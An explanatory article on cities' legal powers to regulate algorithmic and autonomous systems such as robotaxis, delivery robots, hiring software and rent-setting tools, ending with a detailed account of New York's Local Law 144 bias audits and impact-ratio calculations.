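# Cities as regulators of algorithmic and autonomous systems

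## What cities regulate and where their powers come from

City governments have been making rules for algorithmic and autonomous systems since about 2017. Some rules cover software that scores people or sets what they pay, such as programs that employers use to sort job applications and landlords use to set rents. Others cover machines that move through public space without a driver, chiefly robotaxis, which carry paying passengers, and small sidewalk delivery robots. Cities also regulate the algorithms their own agencies use. A city's legal power to make these rules varies by country and, in the United States, by state.

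City power over automated systems varies widely, as New York and San Francisco show. New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers who screen candidates with certain kinds of software to first have the tool independently audited for bias. The city can fine employers who skip the audit up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, with each day of unlawful use counted as a separate violation. San Francisco has no comparable power over robotaxis. According to the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency's *Autonomous Vehicles (AVs) Policy* page, California alone decides whether a company may operate, how many vehicles it runs and where it offers service, and the city "cannot revoke or limit" the state's permits.

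### Police power, home rule and Dillon's rule

The US Constitution does not mention cities. It reserves broad powers to the states, and a city has only the powers its state gives it. The most important is the police power, a general authority to make rules for health, safety and welfare, which is not specific to police officers. Woo, Whittington and Arkin observe in *Urban Robotics* (2018) that cities often rely on this power to regulate firms, and that disputes between states and cities are therefore often about it.

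Courts once used Dillon's rule to decide how much power a city had. John F. Dillon, chief justice of Iowa in the late nineteenth century, thought city governments were extravagant and too ready to do favors for private interests. *Home Rule Reinforcement* (2026), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, divides his rule into a premise and two parts. The premise is that cities owe their existence and all their powers to the state legislature. The first part therefore limits a city to the powers that the legislature grants expressly, those that the express grants necessarily imply, and those indispensable to the city's declared purposes. The second part requires courts to resolve any reasonable doubt against the city. Under a strict version of the rule, a city that wanted to audit hiring software would need a statute that gave it power over hiring.

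Under home rule, a state lets its cities legislate on local matters without asking permission each time. *Home Rule*, by the Kansas legislature's research staff (KLRD), describes a local government as having every power except those that the state expressly prohibits or that conflict with a state statute. Missouri adopted the first constitutional home-rule clause in 1875. The early model gave cities authority to act in "municipal affairs", which lawyers call "initiative", and protection from the legislature within them, which they call "immunity". Judges decided what counted as a municipal affair, often narrowly. Most home-rule states now follow a second model, which an association of American cities proposed in 1953. It gives cities broad initiative, covering nearly the same range of subjects as the legislature's own power, but almost no immunity, because the legislature can override them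 on any of these subjects.

New York and San Francisco both have ample initiative, so none of this explains the contrast between them. The *New York Constitution* lets a local government pass laws on the "safety, health and well-being of persons or property" within it, which easily covers a rule about fair hiring. The *California Constitution* has an equivalent grant of police power. It also has a home-rule clause, section 5 of article XI, under which the ordinances of a city with its own charter, such as San Francisco, prevail over inconsistent state law on municipal affairs. Burdick, Speers and Whitnell, writing for California city officials about the 1879 constitution, describe this as a power to act on local concerns regardless of conflicting statutes. On paper, San Francisco therefore has an immunity that many American cities lack.

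A city's police power has little force over a subject that the state already regulates through its own rules and permits. When New York's city council voted in 2021 to require bias audits of hiring software, no state statute required them. California, by contrast, had set rules for testing driverless cars in 2014 and for running them without a human driver in 2018, and it had given two state agencies the power to issue permits. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) allows the vehicles on the road, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses passenger service.

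### Express, field and conflict preemption

Preemption occurs when state or federal law displaces a city's rule, or when federal law displaces a state's rule. Courts recognize three kinds, and how much a city can still regulate depends on which kind applies.

Express preemption depends on the wording of a statute. If a state legislature bars cities from regulating window-cleaning robots, and a city then requires their owners to buy a license, the license rule is invalid. A judge only has to decide what the ban covers.

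Under field preemption, state law can override local rules without an explicit statement that it does so. For example, a state code for automated elevators might cover design, yearly inspection, operator training and penalties in detail without mentioning cities. If a city then required its own inspection every six months, a building owner could easily comply with both, but a court might still conclude that the state code is so complete that it leaves no room for local additions.

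Conflict preemption applies when a city rule conflicts with a state law, directly or indirectly. If a state requires parking garages to keep camera footage for ninety days and a city orders them to delete it after thirty, no garage can obey both. If the city instead taxed every day of storage after the thirtieth, a garage could pay the tax and keep the footage, but the tax would work against the purpose of the state law. Duke University (2022), in a one-page guide to federal preemption, calls the indirect kind obstacle preemption.

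State courts use their own versions of the scheme. New York's test has two branches, direct conflict and an occupied field, according to *Preemption of Local Laws in New York* by the gun-law research group Giffords. California's test is stricter in one respect, since even a city rule identical to the state's is void. The Supreme Court of California restated in *O’Connell v. City of Stockton* that a local ordinance is void if it duplicates state law, contradicts it, or enters a field that state law fully occupies. The court also listed the signs of an occupied field. One, which matters for rules on vehicles of any kind, is that the state has covered the subject only in part, but a local rule would burden people passing through more than it benefits the locality.

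Stockton's ordinance let the city confiscate vehicles whose drivers used them to buy drugs or solicit prostitutes. State law preempted both provisions. The state's drug code was thorough enough to occupy the field, which invalidated the drug provision. The prostitution provision was invalid under section 21 of the California Vehicle Code, which bars local authorities from enacting an ordinance on any matter the code covers unless the code expressly authorizes it. California's driverless-car statute is part of the same code, so section 21 would seem to apply to robotaxis as well. Woo and colleagues nevertheless treated California as a case of implied preemption, and noted in 2018 that no court had tested its extent. Local rules that might depend on the answer include a ban on driverless cars in a zone near a park, or a lower speed limit for them. A city can adopt neither if the state occupies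 the whole field, but some such rules might survive if state law preempts only those that directly conflict with it.

Courts also tend to resolve doubtful cases differently at the two levels of government. When a federal statute on preemption has more than one plausible reading, the US Supreme Court has told judges to prefer the one that preserves state law. According to *Home Rule Reinforcement*, Dillon's presumption against the city still influences disputes between a state and its cities, even where home rule has replaced the rest of his doctrine. Seventeen states, including New York but not California, added constitutional clauses between 1933 and 1982 to guide courts toward protecting local power. The chapter concludes that these clauses have helped cities moderately in unclear cases but protect them poorly when a legislature explicitly overrides them.

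### Four roles for a city

Regulating private firms is one of four roles open to a city, so a city that cannot regulate a company may still have some influence over it. Regulation draws on the police power and is the role most exposed to preemption. New York regulates employers, and in July 2026 a San Francisco supervisor called for legislation to fine robotaxi companies for interfering with emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026).

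Cities also use algorithms, for instance to detect fraud or send out inspectors. When a city orders its own departments to disclose such a system or stop using it, it is managing its staff and purchases, so it needs no authority over anyone outside the government. A state can still interfere, but the city's authority is more secure here than when it regulates private parties.

As an owner, landlord or buyer, a city can attach conditions to its property and contracts, which lawyers call proprietary power. San Francisco owns its international airport, which lies outside the city limits. The meeting summary *SFCTA reports Waymo permit at SFO* records that Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, needed a permit there in addition to its state permits. By 2018, a company that wanted to test driverless cars in Boston had to sign a memorandum with the city before applying to the Massachusetts transport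 department. Boston's terms restricted the weather and hours in which a car could run and required a safety driver on board. Proprietary power binds only firms that want something the city has, and Boston's memorandum worked because the state had made the city's signature a condition of testing.

Streets are less clearly a city's property than an airport is, because the city manages them for the public and largely under state rules. Managing them still gives the city useful powers. SFMTA (2023), in a presentation to its citizens' council, listed those that remained with San Francisco: traffic regulations, the proper use of lanes and curbs, signals and signs, and enforcement of the rules of the road. In October 2026, city officials kept Waymo and its competitor Zoox out of much of the waterfront during Fleet Week, a naval festival. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* says this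 was the first such exclusion for that event, although the city commonly does the same for other large gatherings.

Where another body makes the decision, a city can only petition it. California cities asked the CPUC to require local authorities' approval for robotaxi service. The commission refused in 2020 because it feared a "patchwork of local regulations", according to Streetsblog SF's *Pros and Cons of the California Public Utility Commission Decision* (2020). San Francisco then pressed for more transparency, performance standards and deployment in stages. State regulators had not yet adopted any of these, according to the county transportation authority's *Resolution No. 26-16* (SFCTA, 2025). SFMTA (2026) filed comments on safety and reliability with the commission in January. After Waymo cars added to gridlock on the Fourth of July, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state's transportation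 secretary for tighter rules during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). In San Diego, transport officials were still calling for more local control in November, according to Murga's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026).

### The instruments

Six instruments recur across these roles. In an audit, an outside examiner tests a system against a stated measure, such as the rate at which a hiring tool passes men and women. An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms a government uses, with their purpose, data and safeguards. A permit is a city's prior consent to an activity that is unlawful without it, and the city can attach a cap on numbers or a duty to share data. A moratorium stops an activity for a limited time, usually while officials work out a lasting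 rule. A ban has no end date and may apply to the city's own departments, private firms or both. A contract term is a promise a supplier or tenant makes in return for the city's money or space, and the city enforces it as a party to the contract.

### Dutch and Finnish municipalities

Amsterdam and Helsinki are in unitary states, with no equivalent of California or New York between the city and the nation. The Dutch and Finnish constitutions protect municipal self-government, which the US Constitution does not mention. A Dutch municipal council may pass ordinances on its own affairs, but they lapse automatically when national law comes to regulate the same subject, an effect close to field preemption. A Finnish municipality may decide to take on new tasks, but it generally needs an act of parliament to impose duties on private people or companies. European Union law, including the data protection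 regulation and the AI Act, takes precedence in both countries. Both cities have published registers of their own algorithms, which required no power over private firms.

### Main measures, 2017 to 2026

- December 2017: San Francisco restricts sidewalk delivery robots and requires a permit to test them.
- January 2018: New York City creates a task force on the automated decision systems of its agencies.
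- May 2019: San Francisco bans the use of face recognition by its own departments.
- September 2020: Amsterdam and Helsinki open algorithm registers. Portland, Oregon, bans face recognition by private businesses in places open to the public.
- November 2021: New York's council passes the hiring-software law, with effect from January 2023.
- December 2022: San Francisco's supervisors adopt a resolution on autonomous-vehicle policy, which SFCTA (2023) lists among the local rules.
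- July 2023: New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection begins to enforce the hiring law on July 5, the date in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.
- August 2023: San Francisco asks the CPUC to suspend its approval of a larger robotaxi service by Waymo and its then competitor Cruise; SFCTA keeps the filing.
- 2024: San Francisco and Philadelphia ban rent-setting software.
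- 2025: Minneapolis bans rent-setting software.
- September 2026: San Diego's council votes unanimously to ask the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate, as reported in Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026).
- October 2026: San Francisco excludes robotaxis from its Fleet Week zone.

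## Three views of what cities should regulate

The law determines how much a city may regulate, but people disagree about how much it should. Some want cities to regulate private firms broadly, on the street, in the workplace and in the housing market. Others want states or national governments to make the rules for anything that firms sell across city lines. A third view is that a city should govern only the systems it owns, buys and runs. Hardly anyone holds one of these views without exceptions. For example, city transport officials who want more local power over robotaxis also want national safety standards for the vehicles.

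### Cities should regulate broadly

Woo and colleagues, a lawyer, an economist of institutions and a roboticist, make the fullest case for local power. They treat regulation as part of engineering. A robot in public space depends on the layout of the street as well as on its own hardware, and cities lay out most streets. A speed limit for delivery robots determines how fast manufacturers build them. A rule that robots must yield to pedestrians forces makers to fit sensors that detect people, whereas the opposite rule changes the street, much as jaywalking laws did when they cleared the roadway for cars. Woo and colleagues conclude that the government responsible for the street should help make these choices.

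Driverless cars "must be designed for the streets that we have today", said Stephanie Dock of Washington, D.C.'s transport department in Route Fifty's *City officials plead for more say in how AVs are deployed* (2024). The National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO) has 100 member cities and transit agencies in the United States and Canada. Its *Principles for Autonomous Vehicles on City Streets* (2024) objects to a new chapter of the federal manual on traffic signs and signals because the chapter directs cities and states to adapt their streets to the cars. NACTO does not think cities should pay for changes that mainly make it easier for companies to operate.

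Harms also appear on city streets before they appear in national statistics. Robotaxi companies report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. According to NACTO, as of 2024 companies did not have to tell the agency when a car shut down in the middle of a street and kept an ambulance from a patient, how many cars they ran, or how far those cars drove. A city's fire department would know about the blocked ambulance the same night. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, trouble between robotaxis and first responders first emerged in the cities where companies deployed early. Other harms fall on people who get no service. NACTO describes companies that put charging depots in low-income neighborhoods where they carried no passengers, which brought residents noise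 and extra traffic.

Lost work is also a local harm, at least when the work is driving. Minneapolis council members who wanted a human monitor in every driverless taxi cited the jobs of Uber and Lyft drivers as well as safety, according to MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026). In San Diego, two council members invited transport workers and labor leaders to join them when they spoke about the expansion of driverless fleets, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles* (2026). State legislators represent drivers as well, but a city council with thousands of drivers among its voters is likely to hear from them sooner.

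The next premise is accountability. NACTO argues that residents who have trouble with robotaxis turn to city leaders, who often have no legal authority to respond. Diana Alarcon, who ran Nashville's transport department, told a conference panel that she learned from a local newspaper that driverless cars were coming and saw them on the road the next day, Route Fifty reported. Arlington County, Virginia, has had a milder version of this experience. Waymo has been mapping roads there with human drivers at the wheel, and a state work group on driverless vehicles has been preparing recommendations. The group had eight legislators as members, with the state police and two state transport agencies attached, but nobody from Arlington. The county board's chair asked for a voice only as the final report went to the legislature, according to All Virginia News' *Arlington wants a say as Virginia lawmakers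 weigh rules for self-driving cars* (2026). Woo and colleagues argue that almost any rule for robots will favor some interests over others, and that local bodies should choose because they face the consequences most directly and answer to voters for them.

The last premise, about evidence, is that a city is what Woo and colleagues call a natural site of experimentation, because a firm tests its product in the same place where it means to sell it. When many cities try different rules, some will fail, but each failure affects only one city, while a state's mistake affects the whole state. For example, Virginia's law on delivery robots defined them as weighing under 50 pounds, which excluded a startup called Marble, whose robot weighed more than 80. Some critics accused one of Marble's competitors of writing the law to keep Marble out. If a single city had set that limit, Marble could have gone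 to another city.

Minneapolis and St. Paul came close to running such an experiment in October 2026. While the Minneapolis council was trying to save its requirement for human monitors from a mayoral veto, St. Paul's council president proposed that the planning commission study driverless vehicles and then suggest safeguards, according to MPR News' *St. Paul council members join Minneapolis in push for regulating driverless rideshare* (2026). If both rules had taken effect, and both cities had counted the same things, such as trips, miles driven empty and blocked fire engines, researchers could have compared neighboring cities with the same weather. Local experiments therefore need some uniformity, at least in measurement, which is roughly why NACTO wants companies to give cities trip data in one standard format.

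Some advocates extend the argument well beyond vehicles. Verhulst and Sloane called this wider idea "AI localism" in Project Syndicate's *Realizing the Potential of AI Localism*. They expect policies fitted to local conditions to create feedback that improves both the policies and the officials behind them. The GovLab's *What does AI Localism look like in action?* (2022) also lists speed as an advantage. *Local Leadership in the Era of AI and the Tech Oligarchy* (2025), from Local Progress, a network of progressive local officials, proposes a still broader program that covers a city's own use of AI, its purchasing, taxes, zoning decisions on data centers and the regulation of harmful AI practices.

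Even with a broad role for cities, Woo and colleagues accept that vehicle safety and cybersecurity, which have little to do with the design of a particular street, may suit state or federal rules. In November 2024, NACTO asked NHTSA to issue safety standards for driverless vehicles within two years. They mainly want local control over how a fleet operates in the city: where it stops, which streets it avoids during an emergency, which neighborhoods it serves and what information its operator gives the transport department.

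The strongest objection to this program is that cities seldom have the staff or information it requires. NACTO's *Robotaxis Aren’t Coming, They’re Here* (2026), a guide for city employees, reports that these employees rarely have data on how robotaxis affect congestion and safety. Most cities pay for the work out of general funds and pull staff away from other projects to do it. NACTO's answer is partly to raise money for new positions. Taxes on ride-hail trips and fees on shared scooters can help fund them, and so could similar fees on robotaxis where the state lets cities charge them.

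That answer helps less with software, where the premise that cities see harm first is also weaker. Anyone on the curb can see a stalled car, but an applicant turned down by a hiring tool sees only their own rejection. Bias becomes visible when somebody compares results across hundreds or thousands of applicants, and a city has no better access to those records than a state does. For hiring tools and rent-setting programs, the case for city action has to rest on accountability and experiment, or on the fact that nobody else has acted.

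### States or nations should make the rules

Woo and colleagues also set out much of the opposing case, more sympathetically than advocates usually do. Its first argument is that a driverless car that is legal in California should not become illegal when it crosses into Nevada, and cars reach city limits far more often than state lines. Software crosses borders even more easily, since a vendor can sell the same screening program to employers everywhere. The Carnegie Endowment observes in its work on government purchasing that technology companies do not want to meet different standards in Los Angeles and San Francisco.

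Testing is expensive, and little of it needs repeating in each city. A serious test of a driverless car would check whether it recognizes cyclists, wheelchair users and a police officer directing traffic by hand, in bad weather and in poor light. If thirty cities each ran that test on the same model, the thirtieth would learn almost nothing new. NACTO's own proposals support this, since it wants NHTSA to develop the standards and to get more resources for the job. It also complains that firefighters have to learn a different procedure for disabling each manufacturer's stalled vehicles. A national rule would let them learn just one. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (2026), from Washington's transport department (DDOT), found a need for integrated federal and state frameworks, alongside preparation by local governments.

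In August 2026, for example, Virginia's work group recommended a phased pilot program under the state's motor vehicle department, according to All Virginia News. One agency would oversee robotaxis, delivery vehicles, buses and heavy trucks, and a company would not have to start again in each county.

A patchwork of local rules is likely to burden small firms most, because much of the cost of compliance does not depend on a firm's size. Suppose meeting one city's requirements costs $50,000 in legal and engineering work. That is $50 per vehicle for a company with 1,000 vehicles in the city, but $5,000 per vehicle for a company with ten, which may decide to stay away. Large firms can therefore tolerate, and sometimes welcome, rules that keep smaller rivals out. The CPUC refused to require local approval of robotaxis because it feared a patchwork.

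Another premise is that city governments are easier to pressure. A state legislature or attorney general has more bargaining power than a city, and cities that compete to attract a technology company may give away too much, a worry Woo and colleagues share. Local politics can also favor people with existing interests to protect. Woo and colleagues compare this problem to neighborhood opposition to housing and cite the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian think tank, which feared that ride-hail companies would persuade cities to outlaw private ownership of driverless cars. The institute praised states that had taken the power away from cities in advance. Someone who holds this view would see the concern for drivers' jobs in Minneapolis as protecting one group at passengers' expense.

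The most serious objection to a local veto is that it can delay a technology that saves lives. In a hypothetical city with 40 road deaths a year, suppose robotaxis would take over a tenth of the driving. If deaths are proportional to miles and robotaxis kill half as many people per mile as the drivers they replace, each year of delay leads to two more deaths. If they kill 50% more people per mile than human drivers, each year of delay prevents two deaths. The strength of the objection therefore depends on the crash evidence, and it grows as fleets grow.

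Mayors sometimes resist their own councils without supporting state control. Jacob Frey of Minneapolis objected to the content of one ordinance, which he called a back-door ban on companies like Waymo, but he asked for "thoughtful regulation for safety", according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). San Francisco's mayor comes closer to supporting state control, since he asked the state for tighter rules during emergencies and so treated it as the right body to act.

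The strongest answer to all this is that a higher government may have the power to regulate and not use it. NACTO noted that in 2024 there were no minimum federal performance standards for driverless cars, and manufacturers certified their own vehicles. *Tuesday's Headlines Do the Robot* (Aued, 2026) still described cities and states as "filling the void" and called for federal rules. Virginia had no specific law on testing or deploying driverless vehicles as late as November 2026. In places like these, the alternative to a city rule is often no rule, so it makes little sense to compare a clumsy city ordinance with an ideal national standard that does not exist. NACTO argues that until federal standards arrive, the federal government should not stop states and cities from setting interim ones.

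Uniformity can also spread a bad rule. Virginia's statewide weight limit hurt a startup, the kind of firm that uniform rules are supposed to protect. Woo and colleagues would wait to standardize until cities have had time to find out what works.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the higher rule should be a floor or a ceiling. A floor sets a minimum and lets a city demand more, while a ceiling forbids the city to add anything. The argument about weak bargaining supports only a floor, because a state minimum is enough to stop a city from giving too much away. Woo and colleagues recommend such a minimum. Only a ceiling would address the concerns about patchworks and local vetoes, because any local addition brings the variation back.

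Another view divides authority by subject. In a joint statement to Congress, the National Governors Association's *State, Territory, and Local Governments Urge Congress to Preserve Roadway Authority*, state and local officials backed strong federal oversight of vehicle design and recalls, and asked in return to keep authority over safety on their own roads. The groups that signed included the US Conference of Mayors, the National League of Cities and the association of state motor vehicle administrators, according to the AASHTO Journal. The statement treats state and local authority together and leaves open which should prevail when states and cities disagree, a question that would have been harder for the groups to agree on.

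The line is also hard to draw. Federal bills have reserved the "performance" of driverless vehicles for national rules, and NACTO and Woo et al. object that the word could cover almost anything a car does. A company might argue that a requirement to serve poorer neighborhoods, or to keep off a street near a fire, affects its cars' performance, while a city would call either requirement ordinary street management.

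### Cities should govern only what they own, buy and run

The narrowest view starts with how cities get their algorithms. Royall (2025) points out in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* that most American cities buy AI systems rather than build them. Five of the seven cities interviewed for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) had no capacity to develop their own. As customers, cities can question vendors before signing a contract.

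These systems also matter a good deal to the people they affect. Royall's examples include deciding who is eligible for benefits, evaluating road improvements and identifying criminal behavior. The Benton Institute's *AI in Local Government*, a review of policy documents from 21 cities and counties, gives the same reason for safeguards, noting that local services affect people's health and safety and that faulty tools can make those services unfair or dangerous. Unlike a shopper who dislikes a store's software, someone who has applied to the city for housing assistance usually cannot go elsewhere, so the city has a stronger duty to know how its software works.

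A city that uses its proprietary power as a buyer has firmer legal footing than one that regulates, and it also gets better information. Before it pays, the city can demand test results, a description of the training data and the right to audit. If the vendor refuses, the city can buy from someone else or do without. A regulator of private hiring tools, by contrast, must first find out which employers use them.

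The weakness of regulating through procurement is that one city is a small customer. Sharma and Adler (2024), in *The Power of the Collective Purse*, concede that local governments acting alone lack the bargaining power to make vendors comply with governance requirements, but argue that this changes when they act together. Their example is the GovAI Coalition, which technology officials in San José, California, organized. StateScoop counted more than 500 officials from 200 local, county and state governments in it. Industry argues for uniform rules on the grounds that vendors do not want to maintain a separate product for each customer. That same reluctance helps the coalition, because a condition that enough governments put in their contracts may end up in the version a vendor sells to everyone. Leila Doty, an AI analyst for San José, also makes the case for this approach in *How Cities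 Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI*.

San José's council has since voted unanimously to support turning the coalition into a nonprofit with a committee on procurement, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. The plan would let the nonprofit raise money from philanthropists, paid events, training and private sponsors. Sponsorship could become awkward if sponsors include companies whose products the members assess.

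These arguments support buying carefully, but they do not yet show that a city should leave private firms alone. Sharma and Adler offer procurement as a promising route "in the absence of substantive AI regulation", which suggests a workaround for missing regulation more than a principle about what cities should do. The strict version of the view seems to have few open defenders in law or public administration. It depends on the further claim that a city with a handful of technical staff does more good by examining its own systems than by pursuing outside firms. One could add that an unenforced law is worse than none, because residents may wrongly believe that somebody has checked a tool. Both claims are plausible for a small city but less convincing for New York, whose consumer protection department has experience regulating businesses.

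Two replies seem especially strong. One is that some purchases avoid much of the usual review. In a full competitive purchase, the cities in *Legacy Procurement Practices* typically followed six steps, which gave their staff several chances to examine a product. Purchases below a cost threshold, which an employee might make with a city payment card, skipped some of these steps. So did "piggyback" purchases, in which one government buys through an existing cooperative agreement. A cheap subscription to an AI service could therefore enter a city office with very little review, even if it handled sensitive decisions. A city can fix this by applying its AI review to every purchase, whatever the price, though this takes more time.

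The other reply is that city contracts have limited reach. An employer that screens applicants, a landlord that uses software to set rents and a robotaxi company may all sell nothing to the city. Better contracts will not affect them unless they use a product that a coalition of governments has already improved. A defender of the narrow view would leave these cases to the state. The view therefore works best when states or nations regulate the market and cities manage their own systems. Like the case for state or national rules, it then depends on the higher government actually regulating.

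### The questions on which the views part

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much a community should be able to refuse a technology that its neighbors accept. Most of it concerns questions of fact and law that the record of city rules can help settle.

- Can a city detect and punish violations? Broad regulation assumes that it can. A city that cannot tell which firms a rule covers, or that lacks the staff to investigate them, would do better to support a state regulator or concentrate on its own systems. New York's hiring law is the main test.

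- Does disclosure change conduct? Audits and algorithm registers often require a firm or an agency to publish something without requiring it to stop anything. They are worth having if applicants, journalists or officials use the information and somebody then behaves differently. If nobody reads them, the narrow view loses one of its cheapest instruments, and so does broad regulation.

- Does a ban hold inside one city's limits? A police department might ask a neighboring force to run a face-recognition search, and a landlord might move to a product that falls just outside a ban's definition. The easier such detours are, the better the case for a rule that covers a larger territory.

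- Do cities see harms that higher regulators miss? Blocked fire engines suggest that they do, at least for vehicles. What matters is whether cities noticed problems that state and federal agencies had overlooked, and whether those problems were serious enough to outweigh any lives that a faster rollout would have saved. San Francisco's experience with robotaxis bears on both points.

- Does variation teach more than it costs? Delivery robots are a useful case because cities and states have set different limits on their weight, speed and numbers. Variation pays off only if governments measure the results and copy the rules that work. Firms bear the cost of complying with different rules whether or not anyone learns from them.

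- Who holds the legal power? A good argument for city regulation is of limited use where the state has forbidden it. NACTO's 2026 guide names Florida and Texas among the states that explicitly bar local rules on robotaxis. In such places the live choice is between governing the city's own systems and persuading the state to act.

- Does any of this carry over to more capable AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction? The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes an informal split in which national governments lead on catastrophic risks and local or state governments lead on everyday encounters with AI. That split is easy to apply to a delivery robot, which stays on one sidewalk and can do only so much damage. An agent may run on computers in another state and act in many cities at once, so a city may know what it did to a resident without having any authority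 over the company that runs it.

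## How New York measures bias in hiring tools

New York's hiring law, Local Law 144, uses one calculation to measure bias. Once a year, an outside auditor works out how often a hiring tool favors applicants of each sex and each race or ethnicity, and the employer publishes the results. The calculation takes little more than division, so it is easy to do and check. But it can miss large disparities, more because of the data than the arithmetic.

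### Who needs an audit

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) applies to employers and employment agencies that use an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) to screen job applicants or employees up for promotion in the city. An AEDT is a computational process that is derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI and produces a score, classification or recommendation used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The council gave spreadsheets, calculators and junk-mail filters as examples of software the law normally excludes.

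The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) published two drafts and held two public hearings before adopting a rule in April 2023 to clarify how employers should apply the law. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers a technique only if it produces a prediction or a classification and a computer at least partly determines which inputs to use and how much weight each one gets. A scoring sheet on which a recruiter gives two points for a degree and three for experience would therefore seem to fall outside the law, even if a computer adds up the points.

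The rule also defines "substantially assist or replace". A tool meets the definition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other evidence. If an employer bases 40% of its decision on a tool's score, 30% on an interview and 30% on work experience, the law applies because the score has the most weight. If each counts for a third, the law applies only if the employer also lets the score overrule the other two. Only the employer knows these weights, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a required audit is missing.

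The law covers jobs located at a New York City office at least part of the time and remote jobs attached to such an office. An employment agency located in the city needs an audit wherever the job is. Apart from employees up for promotion, the law covers only people who have applied for a specific position. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, an employer doesn't need an audit to search a bank of résumés with software and invite some people to apply. If the software excludes most older résumés or most women, those people never become applicants and are missing from the audit figures.

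### The audit, the summary and the notice

An employer may not use a tool whose last audit is more than a year old. The auditor must be independent, which rules out anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and anyone who works for or has a financial interest in the vendor or the employer. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors. A vendor may commission an audit of its own product and share the results with its customers, but the employer remains responsible for making sure the tool has been audited.

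Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit results, or a link to one, in the employment section of its website. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race the auditor did not know. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool. All of this must stay online for at least six months after the tool is last used. The law does not require the employer to publish the full audit.

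Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them, and the notice must include the qualifications or characteristics that the tool will assess. A general notice on the employer's website is enough, even if it doesn't mention a particular job. Candidates can also write to the employer to find out what type of data the tool collects, where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them. The council's law requires the notice to allow candidates to request another selection process, but under DCWP's rule the employer need not provide one. Candidates with a disability may have a stronger claim under other laws.

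Fines accumulate daily. An employer that used one unaudited tool for 30 days could owe up to $44,000, which is $500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the other 29. Each failure to notify a candidate is a separate violation, so an employer that did not notify 200 applicants might owe much more.

The law sets no pass mark, so none of these fines depends on what the audit finds. DCWP confirms that the law does not require "any specific actions based on the results". An employer could learn that its tool advances white applicants at three times the rate of Black applicants, publish the figure and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144. The employer might still violate federal, state or city anti-discrimination laws. DCWP does not enforce those laws and refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

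### Selection rates, scoring rates and impact ratios

Some tools sort candidates, for example into those who get an interview and those who do not. For these the auditor calculates a selection rate for each group and then an impact ratio:

selection rate = people in the group whom the tool selects ÷ people in the group who applied

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

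*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of the audits that employers have published under the law, gives an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool selects 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 for men and 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for women.

Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice works against one group. The women in the example are exactly at that threshold. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". One reason for caution is that chance can push a ratio below 0.8. If the tool had selected 39 women instead of 40, the ratio would have been 0.78. A standard test divides the gap between the two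 selection rates by the amount of random variation to expect. Here it gives about 1.6, and statisticians usually want at least 1.96 before they rule out chance. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same two rates, it gives about 5. New York requires the ratio but does not require this test.

Other tools give each candidate a score, say from 0 to 100, and leave the employer to decide how high is high enough. The auditor then finds the median, the score that splits all the applicants into a higher half and a lower half, and calculates a scoring rate:

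scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median ÷ people in the group whom the tool scored

The impact ratio is a group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. Auditors must calculate it for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations such as Black women or Asian men. DCWP's rule shows why the combinations matter with an invented audit of a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Women as a whole have a ratio of 0.82, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. The ratio is 0.65 for Asian applicants and 0.33 for Asian women.

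A few people's scores can greatly change the ratio for a small group. The same table includes only 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median. If three more had done so, their ratio would have doubled to 0.67. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary gives that group's numbers and the reason. This does little for small audits, since four people out of 168 are 2.4% and still get a ratio. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a reliable ratio. Gerchick and colleagues found that auditors often used this exclusion to leave out the ratios for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders and for American Indians and Alaska Natives.

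New York's audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age, disability or pregnancy. They also do not test whether a tool picks good employees, and a tool that chose people at random would have impact ratios close to 1 in any large group. A low ratio is a reason to look more closely at a tool, but it does not prove illegal discrimination, because it does not account for qualifications.

### What the median misses

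Few employers interview exactly half of their applicants. If a company interviews the top 5%, a comparison at the median may reveal very little about who gets an interview.

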